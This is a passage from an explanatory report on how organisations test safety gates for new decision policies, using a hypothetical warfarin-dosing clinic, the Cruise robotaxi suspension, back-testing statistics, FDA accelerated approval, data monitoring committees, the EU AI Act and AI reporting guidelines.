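Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, so the same behaviour could have looked correct many times before. A collision rate wouldn't have revealed the danger, because it measures how often a car hits something, not what the car does next. Tests with a safety driver would probably have missed it too, because a human driver who had just hit someone would have kept the car still and the program would never have made its next move. Like the clinic's doctors, a safety driver who prevents harm also prevents testers from seeing that the program would have caused it.

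The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October after finding that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The agency said Cruise had at first not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this. It recalled the software in 950 cars the following month, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. The DMV had relied on information from the company it was regulating, as Utah does whenever Doctronic's physicians supply the agreement rates.

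When Cruise was suspended, its passengers could take other taxis, but a state that suspended a prescription program would have to make sure that people on apixaban didn't run out.

Waymo built a much better record under the same permits. A study of 56.7 million driverless miles in several cities found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Waymo's own researchers did the analysis, but it covers more than 50 times the distance in Cruise's early report.

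In 2025 the California DMV proposed making the steps more demanding, with a minimum of 50,000 test miles in each testing phase for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. That would prevent a company from rushing through a stage, though Cruise had driven far more than 50,000 miles without a driver before October 2023. A state law also allows police, from July 2026, to issue a notice to the manufacturer when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the DMV, so this check doesn't depend on mileage or on the company's own account.

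## Testing the check itself before relying on it

A gate lets some harmful policies continue and stops some sound ones, and an organisation should know how often it makes each error before relying on it. Many gates in use lack such figures. According to Solozobov, financial firms commonly treat a score above 0.2 on an index of data shift as a warning, and payment companies often watch a new fraud model for 120 days or more, but neither rule has known error rates. Solozobov proposes his own monitoring scores but leaves each user to work out which score should trigger an intervention.

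### Replaying past decisions

The most direct way to measure the check's error rates is to back-test it on past policies whose full outcomes the organisation already knows.

1. Pick one past policy and hide everything that happened after its first ten weeks.
2. Fit the prediction model to the full records of the other past policies.
3. Run the check on the ten weeks of data and write down the decision to continue, hold or stop.
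4. Reveal the policy's two-year outcome and mark the decision as correct, a false pass or a false stop.
5. Repeat this for every other past policy.

The gate has to stay the same throughout. If an analyst raises the threshold until a false pass disappears, the corrected count shows only that the threshold fits those particular policies. The analyst can tune the threshold in step 2, without using the hidden policy.

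Closely related policies should be hidden together. Suppose a hospital has tried 20 versions of one dosing program. If the analyst hides only version 12, versions 11 and 13 remain in the training data and nearly reveal its result. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), a Netflix study, scores decision rules by the returns they would have earned in past experiments. It assumes that the experiments' effects are independent, but warns that this assumption can fail if experiments test redundant changes or if earlier launches shape later tests. A clinic can't assume independence either, because a dosing rule is often a revision of the previous one.

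A back-test can also make the check look more accurate than it is if the same patients provide both the early data and the final result. An unusually healthy group will have steadier INR readings and fewer strokes than the policy would normally produce, so the prediction and the outcome will agree partly by chance. Sigerson and colleagues explain that this can create a strong apparent link between early and late effects even in placebo experiments, where analysts randomly reassign which patients count as treated. One remedy is to split each policy's patients at random, predict from one half and compare the prediction with the outcome in the other half.

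The two-year outcome is only an estimate of the policy's true value. With 500 patients, its standard error is about 1.4 points, so a policy with a true value of 89% would appear to meet the clinic's 90% minimum almost a quarter of the time. The organisation should mark such borderline cases as uncertain.

The hospital should then repeat the back-test in chronological order, using only the data available at the time. If a policy began in March 2023, a check in May could have used only data from patients who had completed their two years of follow-up by then. Zhao warns that splitting records at random conceals changes in institutions and in treatment. The hospital should also run the same check, unchanged, on records from other hospitals, where staffing, treatment protocols and record systems differ.

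The clinic can't do any of this properly because it has records of only one earlier policy. It can fit its model to its first 4,000 patients and predict the outcomes of the last 1,000. Poor predictions would suggest that the relation between INR readings and later outcomes had changed over time. But even good predictions wouldn't test soft surrogacy, because all 5,000 patients followed the written rule.

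### How many harmful policies it takes

Suppose an organisation wants to show with 95% confidence that its check misses fewer than 5% of harmful policies. If the check missed exactly 5%, the chance of it catching n harmful policies in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1% for 58 policies and 4.8% for 59, so the check has to catch 59 out of 59. If it misses one, the organisation needs 93 harmful policies in total, and if it misses two, 124. Even a good check that misses only 1% of harmful policies has a 45% chance of failing the 59-policy test by missing at least one.

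If one policy in ten is harmful, finding 59 harmful ones takes about 590 past policies, each followed for two years. If the gate stops 10% of the 531 sound policies, the back-test measures the false-stop rate to within about 2.6 percentage points. The organisation learns far more about false stops than about false passes, which are usually the worse error.

A less demanding target may be enough to justify using the gate. In the earlier example, a false pass was 20 times as bad as a false stop, so the organisation should continue a policy only if its probability of being harmful was below about 5%. If one policy in ten is harmful and the gate stops 10% of sound ones, the policies that pass meet this condition as long as the gate misses fewer than about 40% of the harmful ones. Catching six out of six harmful policies would show that, and would take about 60 past policies. If three in ten are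 harmful, the gate must miss fewer than about 10%, and showing that would require catching 28 out of 28. Meeting these targets shows only that following the gate gives better results on average than stopping every policy. A gate that let through a third of harmful policies could meet the first target, but few patients would call it safe.

The HIV experiment by Nam, Chandak and Brunskill included five unsafe policies. Even catching all five would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that their method catches more than 55% of such policies.

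### What a dozen past policies can show

If one in ten policies is harmful, an organisation with 12 past policies should expect about one harmful policy among them, and there is a 28% chance that there are none. If there is one and the check catches it, the organisation can claim with 95% confidence only that the check catches more than 5% of harmful policies. If the other 11 policies all pass, the check probably stops fewer than 24% of sound policies.

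Missing the one harmful policy on record would be more informative than catching it, because a gate that misses only 5% of harmful policies would be unlikely to miss that one. If the gate does miss it, the organisation should find out why before using the gate on anyone.

The organisation can also learn from the size of the errors by comparing each past policy's predicted value with its actual one. Suppose the largest overestimate among the 12 policies was three points. The organisation could then require a predicted value of at least 93% for a new policy that must achieve at least 90%. If the new policy resembles the old ones, so that each of the 13 is equally likely to have the largest overestimate, the chance that its prediction is more than three points too high is at most 1 in 13, or about 8%. With 19 past policies, the limit would be 1 in 20. Conformal prediction uses the same reasoning.

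This method needs 19 policies instead of 590 because its guarantee is much weaker. It limits false passes as a share of all policies, whereas catching 59 out of 59 harmful policies limits them as a share of harmful ones. If one policy in ten is harmful and 5% of all policies are false passes, half of the harmful policies pass the check. The method also can't account for a kind of harm that is missing from the record. The late bleeding in the clinic's example would produce an error of five points, and perhaps none of the 12 earlier policies did anything similar.

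The past policies with complete records are also a biased sample, because hospitals, like online platforms, usually stop the worst policies early. Sigerson and colleagues point out that anyone who tests a surrogate on such a sample has to assume that the surrogate predicts harm as accurately as it predicts benefit.

Using the gate makes this problem worse, because the organisation will observe full outcomes only for policies that pass. If 40 policies pass and two later prove harmful, the organisation knows the gate wrongly passed two. It doesn't know whether the gate stopped 20 other harmful policies or none, so it can't calculate what share of harmful policies the gate catches.

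An organisation that has tested its check on a dozen policies can make only a limited claim. It could say, for example, that its predictions for 12 earlier rules at the same hospital were never more than three points too high, and that one of those rules was harmful. It has no basis for quoting a 5% miss rate from so few policies.

### What simulators can add

A simulator can quickly generate 590 policies, including harmful ones that no doctor would try on patients. Suppose a designer creates 50 warfarin policies that overcorrect the INR and 9 that cause bleeding in the second year without affecting the early readings. A check based on INR might catch all 50 of the first kind and none of the second. Its overall catch rate would be 85%, but that figure depends on how many policies of each kind the designer chose to include. The organisation should therefore report the results for each kind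 of harm separately, which would show that the check missed all nine policies that cause later bleeding.

If a simulator satisfies a check's assumptions and the check still fails there, that is strong evidence against the check. Passing is weaker evidence in its favor, because the simulator was designed to satisfy those assumptions. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) chooses policies using offline data, then tests them in a simulator that follows the same rules as those data. It describes the results as evidence of internal consistency and of best-case transfer to live use.

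*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) simulated 500 portfolios of 200 experiments each. A naive surrogate led to the best launch decisions of the methods compared, although its estimates were biased. Those decisions still fell 36% short of the gain possible with perfect knowledge. In this simulation the surrogate was valid and effects kept their direction, and the paper warns that the result is "not an endorsement of surrogate-only launch rules."

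Simulators are useful for finding weaknesses before a back-test begins. The clinic can't use them to determine how common each kind of harm is, or whether patients with steady INR readings under the learned rule will avoid strokes.

### Pooling many past experiments

Sigerson and colleagues report that the platform experts similarly agreed, broadly, that a company can't validate a surrogate without running at least some long-run experiments. The experts thought that even a few would be very valuable, because each one lets the company compare a prediction with a real long-term result. Learning a new surrogate from experiments alone takes more long-run experiments, at least one for each component.

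Participants from two organisations said that decisions based on their surrogates had largely agreed with decisions based on long-term outcomes. But the experts cautioned that such comparisons often include too few long experiments to reveal a broken assumption. They also thought that a surrogate works well only for experiments of the same class as those it was learned from, so a surrogate learned from changes to notifications could mislead a team changing how it ranks posts. Similarly, a check that worked for past changes in warfarin dosing might fail for a new drug.

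*PROXIMA* (2026) scores an early measure by how often it would have led to the right launch decision in past experiments, and identifies groups of users for whom the measure is unreliable. The paper advises companies to calculate the score before relying on the measure, recalculate it over time and monitor those groups separately. It classes a measure as a strong candidate if it gets the direction of the effect right at least 95% of the time. That standard is too weak for a safety gate, because if one past change in twenty was harmful, a measure that always predicted a benefit would reach 95% while missing every harmful change.

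Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, used 196 finished experiments from the delivery company DoorDash to predict an experiment's effect on day 55 from its effects on days 6 to 19. Their method treats each experiment's result as one data point, whereas a surrogate index is fitted to data on individual people. For a new experiment, the method finds the past experiments whose early effects followed the most similar course and fits a regression to those.

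The method assumes that all the experiments are independent draws from one population, instead of making the usual surrogacy assumption. A treatment can keep affecting people after day 20, as long as similar past treatments did so in a similar way.

The researchers tested it in chronological order, fitting it to the first 50 experiments and predicting the next 50, then repeating this with the first 60, and so on up to 140. At each stage they chose the number of matches using only the earlier experiments. They report substantially smaller errors than a method that predicts the treated and untreated groups separately. They also ran about 1,000 tests comparing how early effects predicted late ones in the closest past results and in the rest. About 77% of the tests found a significant difference, which supports the platform experts' view that a surrogate should be learned from similar experiments.

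The back-test measures the average size of the errors but not how many harmful changes would have passed, which is the most important number for a safety gate. The method doesn't yet provide prediction intervals. The groups of 50 test experiments overlap heavily, so the ten rounds are not independent confirmations. Matching on early effects also can't predict late harm unless some past experiments began the same way and then turned harmful.

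Few hospitals could use the method on their own, because a regression on 14 daily effects needs at least 15 past experiments and usually many more. Several hospitals could pool data from their past rule changes if they recorded the same outcomes over the same period and kept comparison groups.

### A checklist and a ladder

Two published proposals set out what researchers should examine before trusting a healthcare policy. Rhee wrote a six-step checklist after the apparent gain in the stroke registry disappeared.

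| Step | What it requires | Mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report fitted Q-evaluation, and don't rely on direct Q-values alone if they are at least twice as large | The check |
| 2 | Have an effective sample size of at least 10% of the records before using importance sampling | The check |
| 3 | Calculate an E-value for unmeasured confounding | The check |
| 4 | Remove baseline severity from the reward and repeat the estimate | The check |
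| 5 | Compare the result with methods other than reinforcement learning | The check |
| 6 | See whether the findings hold across subgroups | The policy |

The first five steps check whether one estimate for one policy is believable. They don't measure how often a gate based on such estimates is wrong. A failed step doesn't necessarily end the evaluation. Rhee's data failed step 2, but the study continued with fitted Q-evaluation.

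The 10% threshold is easy to apply but somewhat arbitrary. An effective sample size of 20 patients from 100 records would pass, but one of 100,000 from ten million records would fail despite providing much more information. An organisation should therefore also set a minimum effective sample size.

Zhao's evidence ladder covers a longer period, from defining the problem to monitoring a policy in use.

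| Rung | Question | Mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Do the states, actions and rewards represent the clinical problem? | Both |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | The check |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve the expected outcome? | The policy |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes in patients, practice and assumptions? | Both |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help when staff use it? | The policy |
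| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after deployment? | The policy |

The choice of reward affects both the policy and the check, because the same reward is often used to train the policy and to evaluate it. If a clinic's reward counts days in range but omits bleeding, the resulting policy can be bad and still pass the check.

Rhee's checklist falls mostly within the second, third and fourth rungs. It is more useful to an analyst who needs a number to compare with a threshold, whereas the ladder shows how much work remains after a good retrospective result. A policy could pass all six of Rhee's steps without any patient having followed it. Zhao asks researchers to name the highest rung they have reached, which would make it harder to present a simulation as clinical validation.

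Both recommend estimating with several methods, but the methods can agree and all be wrong, as in the frailty example. Zhao therefore treats agreement as a diagnostic and still expects researchers to examine the assumptions the methods share.

Nobody has validated either proposal as a predictor of safe deployment. Rhee says that the checklist came from experience with one registry and was neither pre-registered nor externally validated. When Rhee applied it to three widely cited studies, none had reported fitted Q-evaluation or steps 4 to 6. These omissions are gaps in the studies' evidence, but they don't show that the policies would harm patients. Zhao's ladder comes from a narrative review, and Zhao states that the accompanying "evidence card", a structured record of what a study has established, is "not a regulatory certification".

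To validate either proposal, researchers would have to score many policies before deployment, including dozens of harmful ones, and then compare the outcomes of the high and low scorers. Neither proposal asks for a back-test of the gate, so an organisation should add one.

### What to fix in advance

The clinic should write its protocol before the first patient starts. It might look like this.

| Item | The clinic's rule |
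|---|---|
| Outcome and horizons | Stroke or major bleeding within two years, with one check after 500 patients have completed ten weeks |
| Threshold | At least 90% of patients reach two years unharmed |
| Tolerated errors | At most a 5% chance of passing a policy below the threshold, provided that unpredicted late harm is no more than one point |
| Subgroups | Separate minimums for frail patients and those with kidney disease, and a minimum number of each |
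| Overrides | Any treating doctor can pause the policy for a patient, but only a named safety committee can overrule a stop |
| Follow-up | Two years for every patient, including those who stop following the policy |

The clinic subtracts the allowance for late harm from the estimate, along with the margin for sampling error. With an allowance of one point, a new policy exactly as good as the old one, at 92%, has about a 78% chance of passing. With two points, the chance falls to about 5%. Because an allowance that seems small can make the check reject nearly every policy that is only as good as the old one, the clinic should calculate these chances for several possible true values before it settles on the rule.

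It should also state how it will handle missing data, what it will do if the result is "hold", and which software version it is testing, since a changed program is a new policy.

If too few frail patients enrol to reach the minimum number, the clinic should keep restricting the policy's use among them and shouldn't treat the lack of a visible problem as a pass.

Overrides make error rates in practice differ from those measured in a back-test. Suppose the gate stops 8 of 10 unsafe policies. If managers overrule a quarter of all stops without knowing which policies are unsafe, the organisation will on average stop only 6. The committee should therefore include nobody who developed the policy, record its reasons before seeing later results, and count overruled stops separately in future back-tests. Zhao's evidence card also covers who is responsible for approval, how the organisation will withdraw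 the policy and what would trigger a new evaluation.

Follow-up protects the patients and also tests the check. If the clinic passes its policy with an estimate of 93.5%, it should record in advance that it expects the two-year result for the same 500 patients to fall between about 91% and 96%. In the late-bleeding example, where the true value is 88.5%, the result would almost certainly be below 91%. The clinic would then have to stop the policy, if the accumulating strokes and bleeds had not already forced it to, and re-examine every other policy that had passed the same check.

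## What regulators and reporting guidelines require

No single law governs a check like the clinic's. The closest rules concern drugs, clinical trials and medical software. Statutes and regulations are legally binding. FDA guidance is advice on how to comply with them, and a company may take another approach if it satisfies the law. Researchers write reporting guidelines, which matter mainly because journals ask authors to follow them.

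### Approving a drug on an early measure

The closest legal precedent is accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early evidence and confirm the benefit later. The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* allows this when a drug affects a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit".

The company must show that the drug changes the early measure, with the same substantial evidence needed for any other approval. It must also show that this change is reasonably likely to help patients. In its draft guidance *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), FDA calls this second finding a matter of judgment that depends on the biology of the disease and the available data. FDA does not specify how much evidence is enough because that varies from case to case.

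For the clinic, the first claim would be that the learned rule stabilizes more patients' INR, and the second that stabilizing it prevents strokes and bleeds. Ten weeks of INR readings can support the first claim fairly well but provide almost no further evidence for the second.

In its draft, the FDA gives examples of measures that predict outcomes well and badly. Blood pressure predicts strokes well enough to support ordinary approval. For sickle cell disease, the agency has granted accelerated approval based on a rise in haemoglobin of more than 1 gram per decilitre after 24 weeks. But when a drug lowers an infected patient's temperature, that doesn't predict any effect on the infection. The FDA also cites drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats without the expected benefit, the best-known example of the surrogate paradox. It considers trial-level evidence the strongest support for a surrogate,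 and the clinic has no such evidence for dosing rules.

The clinic would also fail an earlier test for accelerated approval, which is for serious conditions that existing treatments don't address well enough. Under the clinic's existing rule, 92% of patients go two years without a stroke or major bleed.

### The 2022 reform

For years, some companies were slow to confirm the benefits of drugs they were already selling. More than a year after approval, some confirmatory studies had no final protocol or had enrolled no patients, according to *New Draft Guidance From FDA Explains When an Accelerated Approval Trial Is "Underway"*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Congress responded with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which became law on 29 December 2022 as part of a spending bill, according to the law firm Cooley's *FDORA Changes to the FDA Accelerated Approval Program* (2023).

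The FDA must now set the conditions for the confirmatory study by the day it approves the drug. These can include enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report their progress about every 180 days, and the agency publishes what they report. The reform also created a council inside the agency to keep its decisions consistent. The council publishes a yearly report, such as FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025*.

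The most important change lets the FDA refuse approval until the confirmatory study has started. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, senior FDA official Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay told a conference that under the agency's regulations, such studies had always been supposed to be underway. But she said "we couldn't say no" if a drug met every other criterion.

In March 2024 the FDA turned down odronextamab, a cancer drug from Regeneron, because of enrolment in its confirmatory trials. According to BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials 'Underway'?*, a Regeneron executive complained that nobody knew what "well underway" meant. The FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) proposed three conditions for a trial to count as underway: it has a realistic completion date, the company's progress and plans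 make timely completion likely, and enrolment has begun. If patients would be unlikely to join or stay in a trial once they could get the drug elsewhere, the agency may want enrolment to be complete before approval.

The FDA also allows a company to use a single trial to seek approval, based on a planned early analysis of the surrogate, and then to measure the real benefit by continuing to follow the same patients. The clinic's plan to follow its first 500 patients for two years has the same structure, but the FDA usually expects a randomised comparison, which the clinic lacks.

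The statute binds companies and the FDA, but it leaves the FDA considerable freedom. The agency "may" require a study, and it must publish its reason if it doesn't. The two guidance documents are only drafts. Clinical Leader (2026), a trade publication, reported in May that the FDA had still not finalized its accelerated approval guidance.

Withdrawing a drug is slower than stopping a dosing rule. The FDA can withdraw approval if the company doesn't pursue its study diligently, if the study fails to confirm the benefit, if other evidence shows that the drug isn't safe or effective, or if the company promotes the drug misleadingly. But the agency must first give notice and an explanation, offer a meeting and an appeal, take and respond to public comments, and consult an advisory committee if the company asks and none has already advised on the issue. Congress intended this procedure to be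 fast. Before Congress reformed the process, it could take years. For example, the confirmatory trial of Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, failed in 2019, but the FDA didn't withdraw approval until April 2023.

### How many early approvals held up

Accelerated approval has three decades of early decisions and later results, a record no hospital's safety check can match. In *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025) followed all 167 cancer indications (approved uses of a drug, which can have several) that the FDA granted accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the agency had converted 102 indications (61%) to regular approval, 31 (19%) had been withdrawn and 34 (20%) were still pending.

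Of the 133 indications with a final result, 23% were withdrawn. The share for all 167 will be 19% if every unresolved indication is confirmed and 39% if none is. The final share may be above 23%, because more effective drugs tend to be confirmed sooner. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, another study of these approvals, found that drugs that prolonged survival reached regular approval after a median of 2.15 years, compared with 3.70 years for the others. However, some of the 34 unresolved indications are simply recent.

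The early evidence was often weak. The main trials in the 133 resolved cases had a median of 130 patients, and 68% had no comparison group. In 84%, the main measure was the share of patients whose cancer responded to treatment. When Tibau and colleagues rated the trials on a European scale of clinical benefit, 66% of those they could rate showed low benefit, and these indications had four to five times the odds of withdrawal. The size of an early effect therefore helped predict whether it would last, and a gate could take this into account.

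Counting every withdrawal as a false pass and every conversion as a success would be wrong. Of the 31 withdrawals, only 12 were for lack of benefit, while 10 involved concerns about safety or efficacy and 9 happened because no confirmatory data arrived. Conversion is also a lenient standard. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work showing that more than half of accelerated approvals relied on a surrogate again in the confirmatory trial, and a finding that only 20% of the cancer indications confirmed between 1992 and 2017 had been shown to lengthen patients' lives.

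Their own study estimated that about 179,000 patients in Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, received drugs for 90 cancer indications approved early between 2012 and 2020. About 17% took a drug for an indication that was later withdrawn, and 45% took one for an indication where it improved survival. The researchers estimate that patients gained about 76,000 years of life, but three of the 90 approvals account for 68% of that. These figures are rough because the researchers inferred each drug's indication from one insurer's claims and used a simple model of survival.

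Supporters of the programme point to successes such as the cancer drug Keytruda, which its manufacturer, Merck, claims reached patients about three years sooner. *Strengthening the FDAs Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026), a report from ICER, an institute that assesses the value of drugs, cites this claim. It also describes the dispute over Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved in 2021 and that initially cost $56,000 a year.

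A 23% failure rate can be acceptable when patients have few alternatives. By the earlier formula for weighing the two errors, continuing at that rate makes sense only if a false pass is less than about 3.3 times as bad as a false stop. For someone with an untreatable cancer, being denied a drug that works may well be worse than taking one that doesn't. The clinic considers a false pass 20 times as bad as a false stop, so it can't justify its gate by pointing to the FDA's.

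Confirmation is also often late. Indications that were later withdrawn had spent a median of 3.8 years on the market if the confirmatory trial had begun by approval, and 7.3 years if it hadn't. This difference supports the 2022 reform, although it is based on only 31 withdrawals. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (2026) found that 18 of 67 US cancer approvals still awaiting confirmation had passed their deadline.

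The record shows what happened to drugs that passed, but not how many of the drugs the FDA refused would have helped, a gap that back-testing shares. It also covers only some of the approvals based on surrogates. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study that found that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended existing drugs to new uses based on surrogates. Regular approval doesn't carry the same duty to confirm the benefit.

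### Independent data monitoring committees

While a trial is running, an independent data monitoring committee can look at the results and recommend stopping. One such committee discovered the deaths in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. The FDA published its main advice on these committees in 2006 and a draft revision in 2024.

A data monitoring committee may have as few as three members. It needs doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician who understands interim analyses. Committees for large trials may also include an ethicist or a patient representative. Members should have no significant financial stake in the result, and doctors who enrol patients in the trial shouldn't serve.

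The committee's meetings usually have two parts. The company and the investigators can attend the open part, which covers enrolment, missing data and other matters that don't reveal which treatment is doing better. In the closed part, members review an independent statistician's report, which shows outcomes separately for each treatment group. The FDA advises that members should generally know which group received which treatment, because they need this to weigh a benefit in one outcome against a harm in another.

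No one running the trial sees these comparisons. If doctors learned that the new treatment was doing slightly worse, they might stop enrolling their sickest patients, and the remaining data would no longer be a fair test. For the same reason, staff at the clinic who prescribe under the learned rule shouldn't see its running estimate.

A committee can recommend stopping because the treatment clearly works, because it does harm, or because the trial has almost no chance of showing a benefit. The protocol normally contains stopping boundaries, but the committee treats them as guides and also considers whether the results for different outcomes agree, whether the data are complete and what other trials have found. Committees commonly recommend stopping for harm on weaker evidence than they would need to stop for benefit, since patients have less to gain from a precise estimate of how harmful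 a treatment is.

A committee has more room for judgment than the clinic's gate. Its members don't gain from either answer, so it protects against wishful decisions, as a gate fixed in advance does. It can also respond to a harm that nobody anticipated when writing the rule. The clinic could use both. The gate would determine the default decision, and the committee could stop the policy earlier but would need a written reason to override a stop.

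The committee only makes recommendations, and the company or institution that sponsors the trial decides. US regulations don't require a committee for most trials, but they do for emergency research in which patients can't give consent. For other trials, the FDA recommends a committee mainly when the trial is large and long and the outcome is death or serious illness. A trial of the clinic's policy fits that description well. The FDA's advice doesn't prescribe a particular boundary or error rate.

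### Planned changes to medical software

A company normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to an authorised medical device, which is inconvenient if it wants to retrain the device's software every few months. The 2022 law that reformed accelerated approval also lets the company include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The plan describes future changes and the tests they must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without another application.

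In guidance that it finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan for AI-enabled software have three parts.

1. A description of the planned changes, which should be few and specific enough to test.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the company will release the update and inform users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, including how several changes might interact.

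If a change fails its test, the company shouldn't release it. The three-part format is only advice, but under the statute, a company that departs from its plan loses the exemption from a new review.

Neither the statute nor the guidance uses the term "decision policy", so whether a new policy could fall within a plan depends on what changes. Suppose a company sells the learned warfarin rule and has an authorised plan to retrain it each year on new records. The retrained program is a new decision policy, because it will recommend different doses in some cases. It could probably fall within the plan, because the inputs, target INR and patients stay the same and a doctor still approves each dose. A version that adds another drug or sets doses without a doctor would very likely have a new intended use, which a plan does not allow. The clinic's original switch from a written rule to a learned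 one couldn't qualify, because there was no authorised device to modify.

Testing such a change is harder than testing most medical software. A program that detects tumours in scans can be tested on old scans with known diagnoses. Patient records don't contain the correct dose, because they show only the outcome of the dose each patient received. The company would have to use off-policy evaluation, with its problems of coverage and confounding, or include a short live run in the protocol. A plan could specify a gate like the clinic's for that run, but the FDA's guidance sets no error rate for it.

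### Software that only advises doctors

Some software never reaches this stage because US law doesn't treat it as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions.

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It works with medical information about a patient or with other medical knowledge, such as guidelines.
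- It supports or makes recommendations to health professionals, as opposed to patients.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that sets warfarin doses by itself or advises patients directly fails the third condition. If a doctor approves each dose, the fourth condition is the difficult one to meet. A doctor can easily review a written rule, such as one that raises the dose by 10% when the INR is 1.7, but a learned rule may give a dose without any reason that the doctor could check against their own knowledge.

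The FDA has also relaxed its interpretation. Its 2022 guidance generally classed software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. In January 2026, the agency revised the guidance and said it didn't intend to enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Warfarin dosing may not fit this exception. Doctors in the trials that Petch and colleagues studied responded to a low INR in very different ways, which suggests they saw more than one reasonable choice.

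The four conditions are legally binding because they are in the statute, but the FDA's interpretation of them is advisory. If the clinic's software is exempt, the FDA won't review it before use, and the clinic's own check may be the only formal test of the policy before the clinic uses it for every patient. The exemption depends on what the software does and how doctors use it, not on evidence that its recommendations improve health.

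### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law and comes closer to requiring a gate. It doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it wouldn't apply to the clinic's old dosing rule even if a computer carried it out, but it would apply to the learned rule.

The EU AI Act's strictest general requirements apply to high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions generally needs such an assessment. The learned rule would therefore normally be high-risk if a company sold it in the EU.

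The Act requires the company to test the system before putting it on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the company has defined in advance and that suit the system's intended purpose. This is the closest any of these laws comes to the clinic's 90% minimum and 5% tolerance for error, but the Act lets the company choose the numbers. It also requires suitable accuracy throughout the system's life and, for systems that keep learning, protection against feedback loops in which biased outputs become new training data.

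**Human oversight.** The company must design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice automation bias, override its output and stop it. The organisation that uses the system, such as the clinic, must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and must monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the company. The Act sets no minimum rate at which doctors must catch dangerous recommendations, so a clinic could formally comply even if its doctors approved nearly everything.

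The Act requires the company to have a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance after sale, for as long as the system is in use. That is longer than the clinic's two years, and it would cover the late bleeding that a ten-week check misses if the plan counts strokes and bleeds as well as INR readings. The Act does not specify which of these the plan must count.

The Act also has an equivalent of the American change plans. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but for a system that keeps learning after sale, changes don't count as substantial if the company specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them. As in the US, yearly retraining could probably qualify for this exception, but a new drug probably couldn't.

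None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that triage emergency patients. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

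Medical-device law applies in the meantime. It requires a company to have clinical evidence before sale and a plan for monitoring afterwards. The company must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient has died, and the outside body must approve changes that could affect safety. The AI Act is designed to fit into this system, so one body assesses the device under both laws, and the company can combine the documents and monitoring plans. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a further change that would stop the high-risk duties from applying directly to medical devices. If the EU adopts it, device law will matter more to a dosing program than the AI Act does.

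### Reporting guidelines for early studies and trials

Three guidelines specify what researchers should report when they study an AI system in patient care. They don't authorise anything, and a study can follow them fully and still show that a policy is harmful. They are useful to a clinic because they require researchers to report the information it would need to judge someone else's early result.

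*DECIDE-AI*, published by an international group of experts in 2022, covers the first small studies in which a system influences real care. The clinic's ten weeks fall at this stage. The guideline has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers should describe both the patients and the users, including the users' training and experience. They should report how often users departed from the system's recommendations and why, any errors and malfunctions with their consequences for patients, and whether users' performance changed as they got used to the system. If the developers altered the system during the study, researchers should report when, why and what happened to the results afterwards.

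Records of overrides and changes to the policy matter most in a staged deployment, because they help a reader separate the policy's effect from the doctors' corrections and see which version produced the result. The Utah pilot's published agreement rates would cover only part of the list.

*SPIRIT-AI* and *CONSORT-AI*, both from 2020, apply to larger trials. *SPIRIT-AI* covers trial protocols and adds 15 items to the general guidelines, while *CONSORT-AI* covers reports of the results and adds 14. Under both, researchers should state the exact version of the algorithm, how staff select and enter its input data, what happens when data are missing or of poor quality, how people use the output, and what skills they need. The protocol should also explain how the researchers will find and analyse the system's errors, or justify not doing so, and the final report should give the results of that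 analysis.

*SPIRIT-AI* extends general trial guidelines that already cover interim safety checks. Under these guidelines, a protocol should describe any interim analyses and stopping rules, who will see the interim results, and who makes the final decision to stop. It should also state whether the trial has a data monitoring committee and whether that committee is independent, or explain why the trial doesn't need one. A clinic that followed *SPIRIT-AI* would have to publish its stopping rule in the protocol, but it could choose any rule.

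Neither trial guideline has an item specifically for programs that keep learning during the trial. Researchers can report the starting version and each later change, but readers would still have to decide whether the average result describes the final version.

### Legal force and error rates

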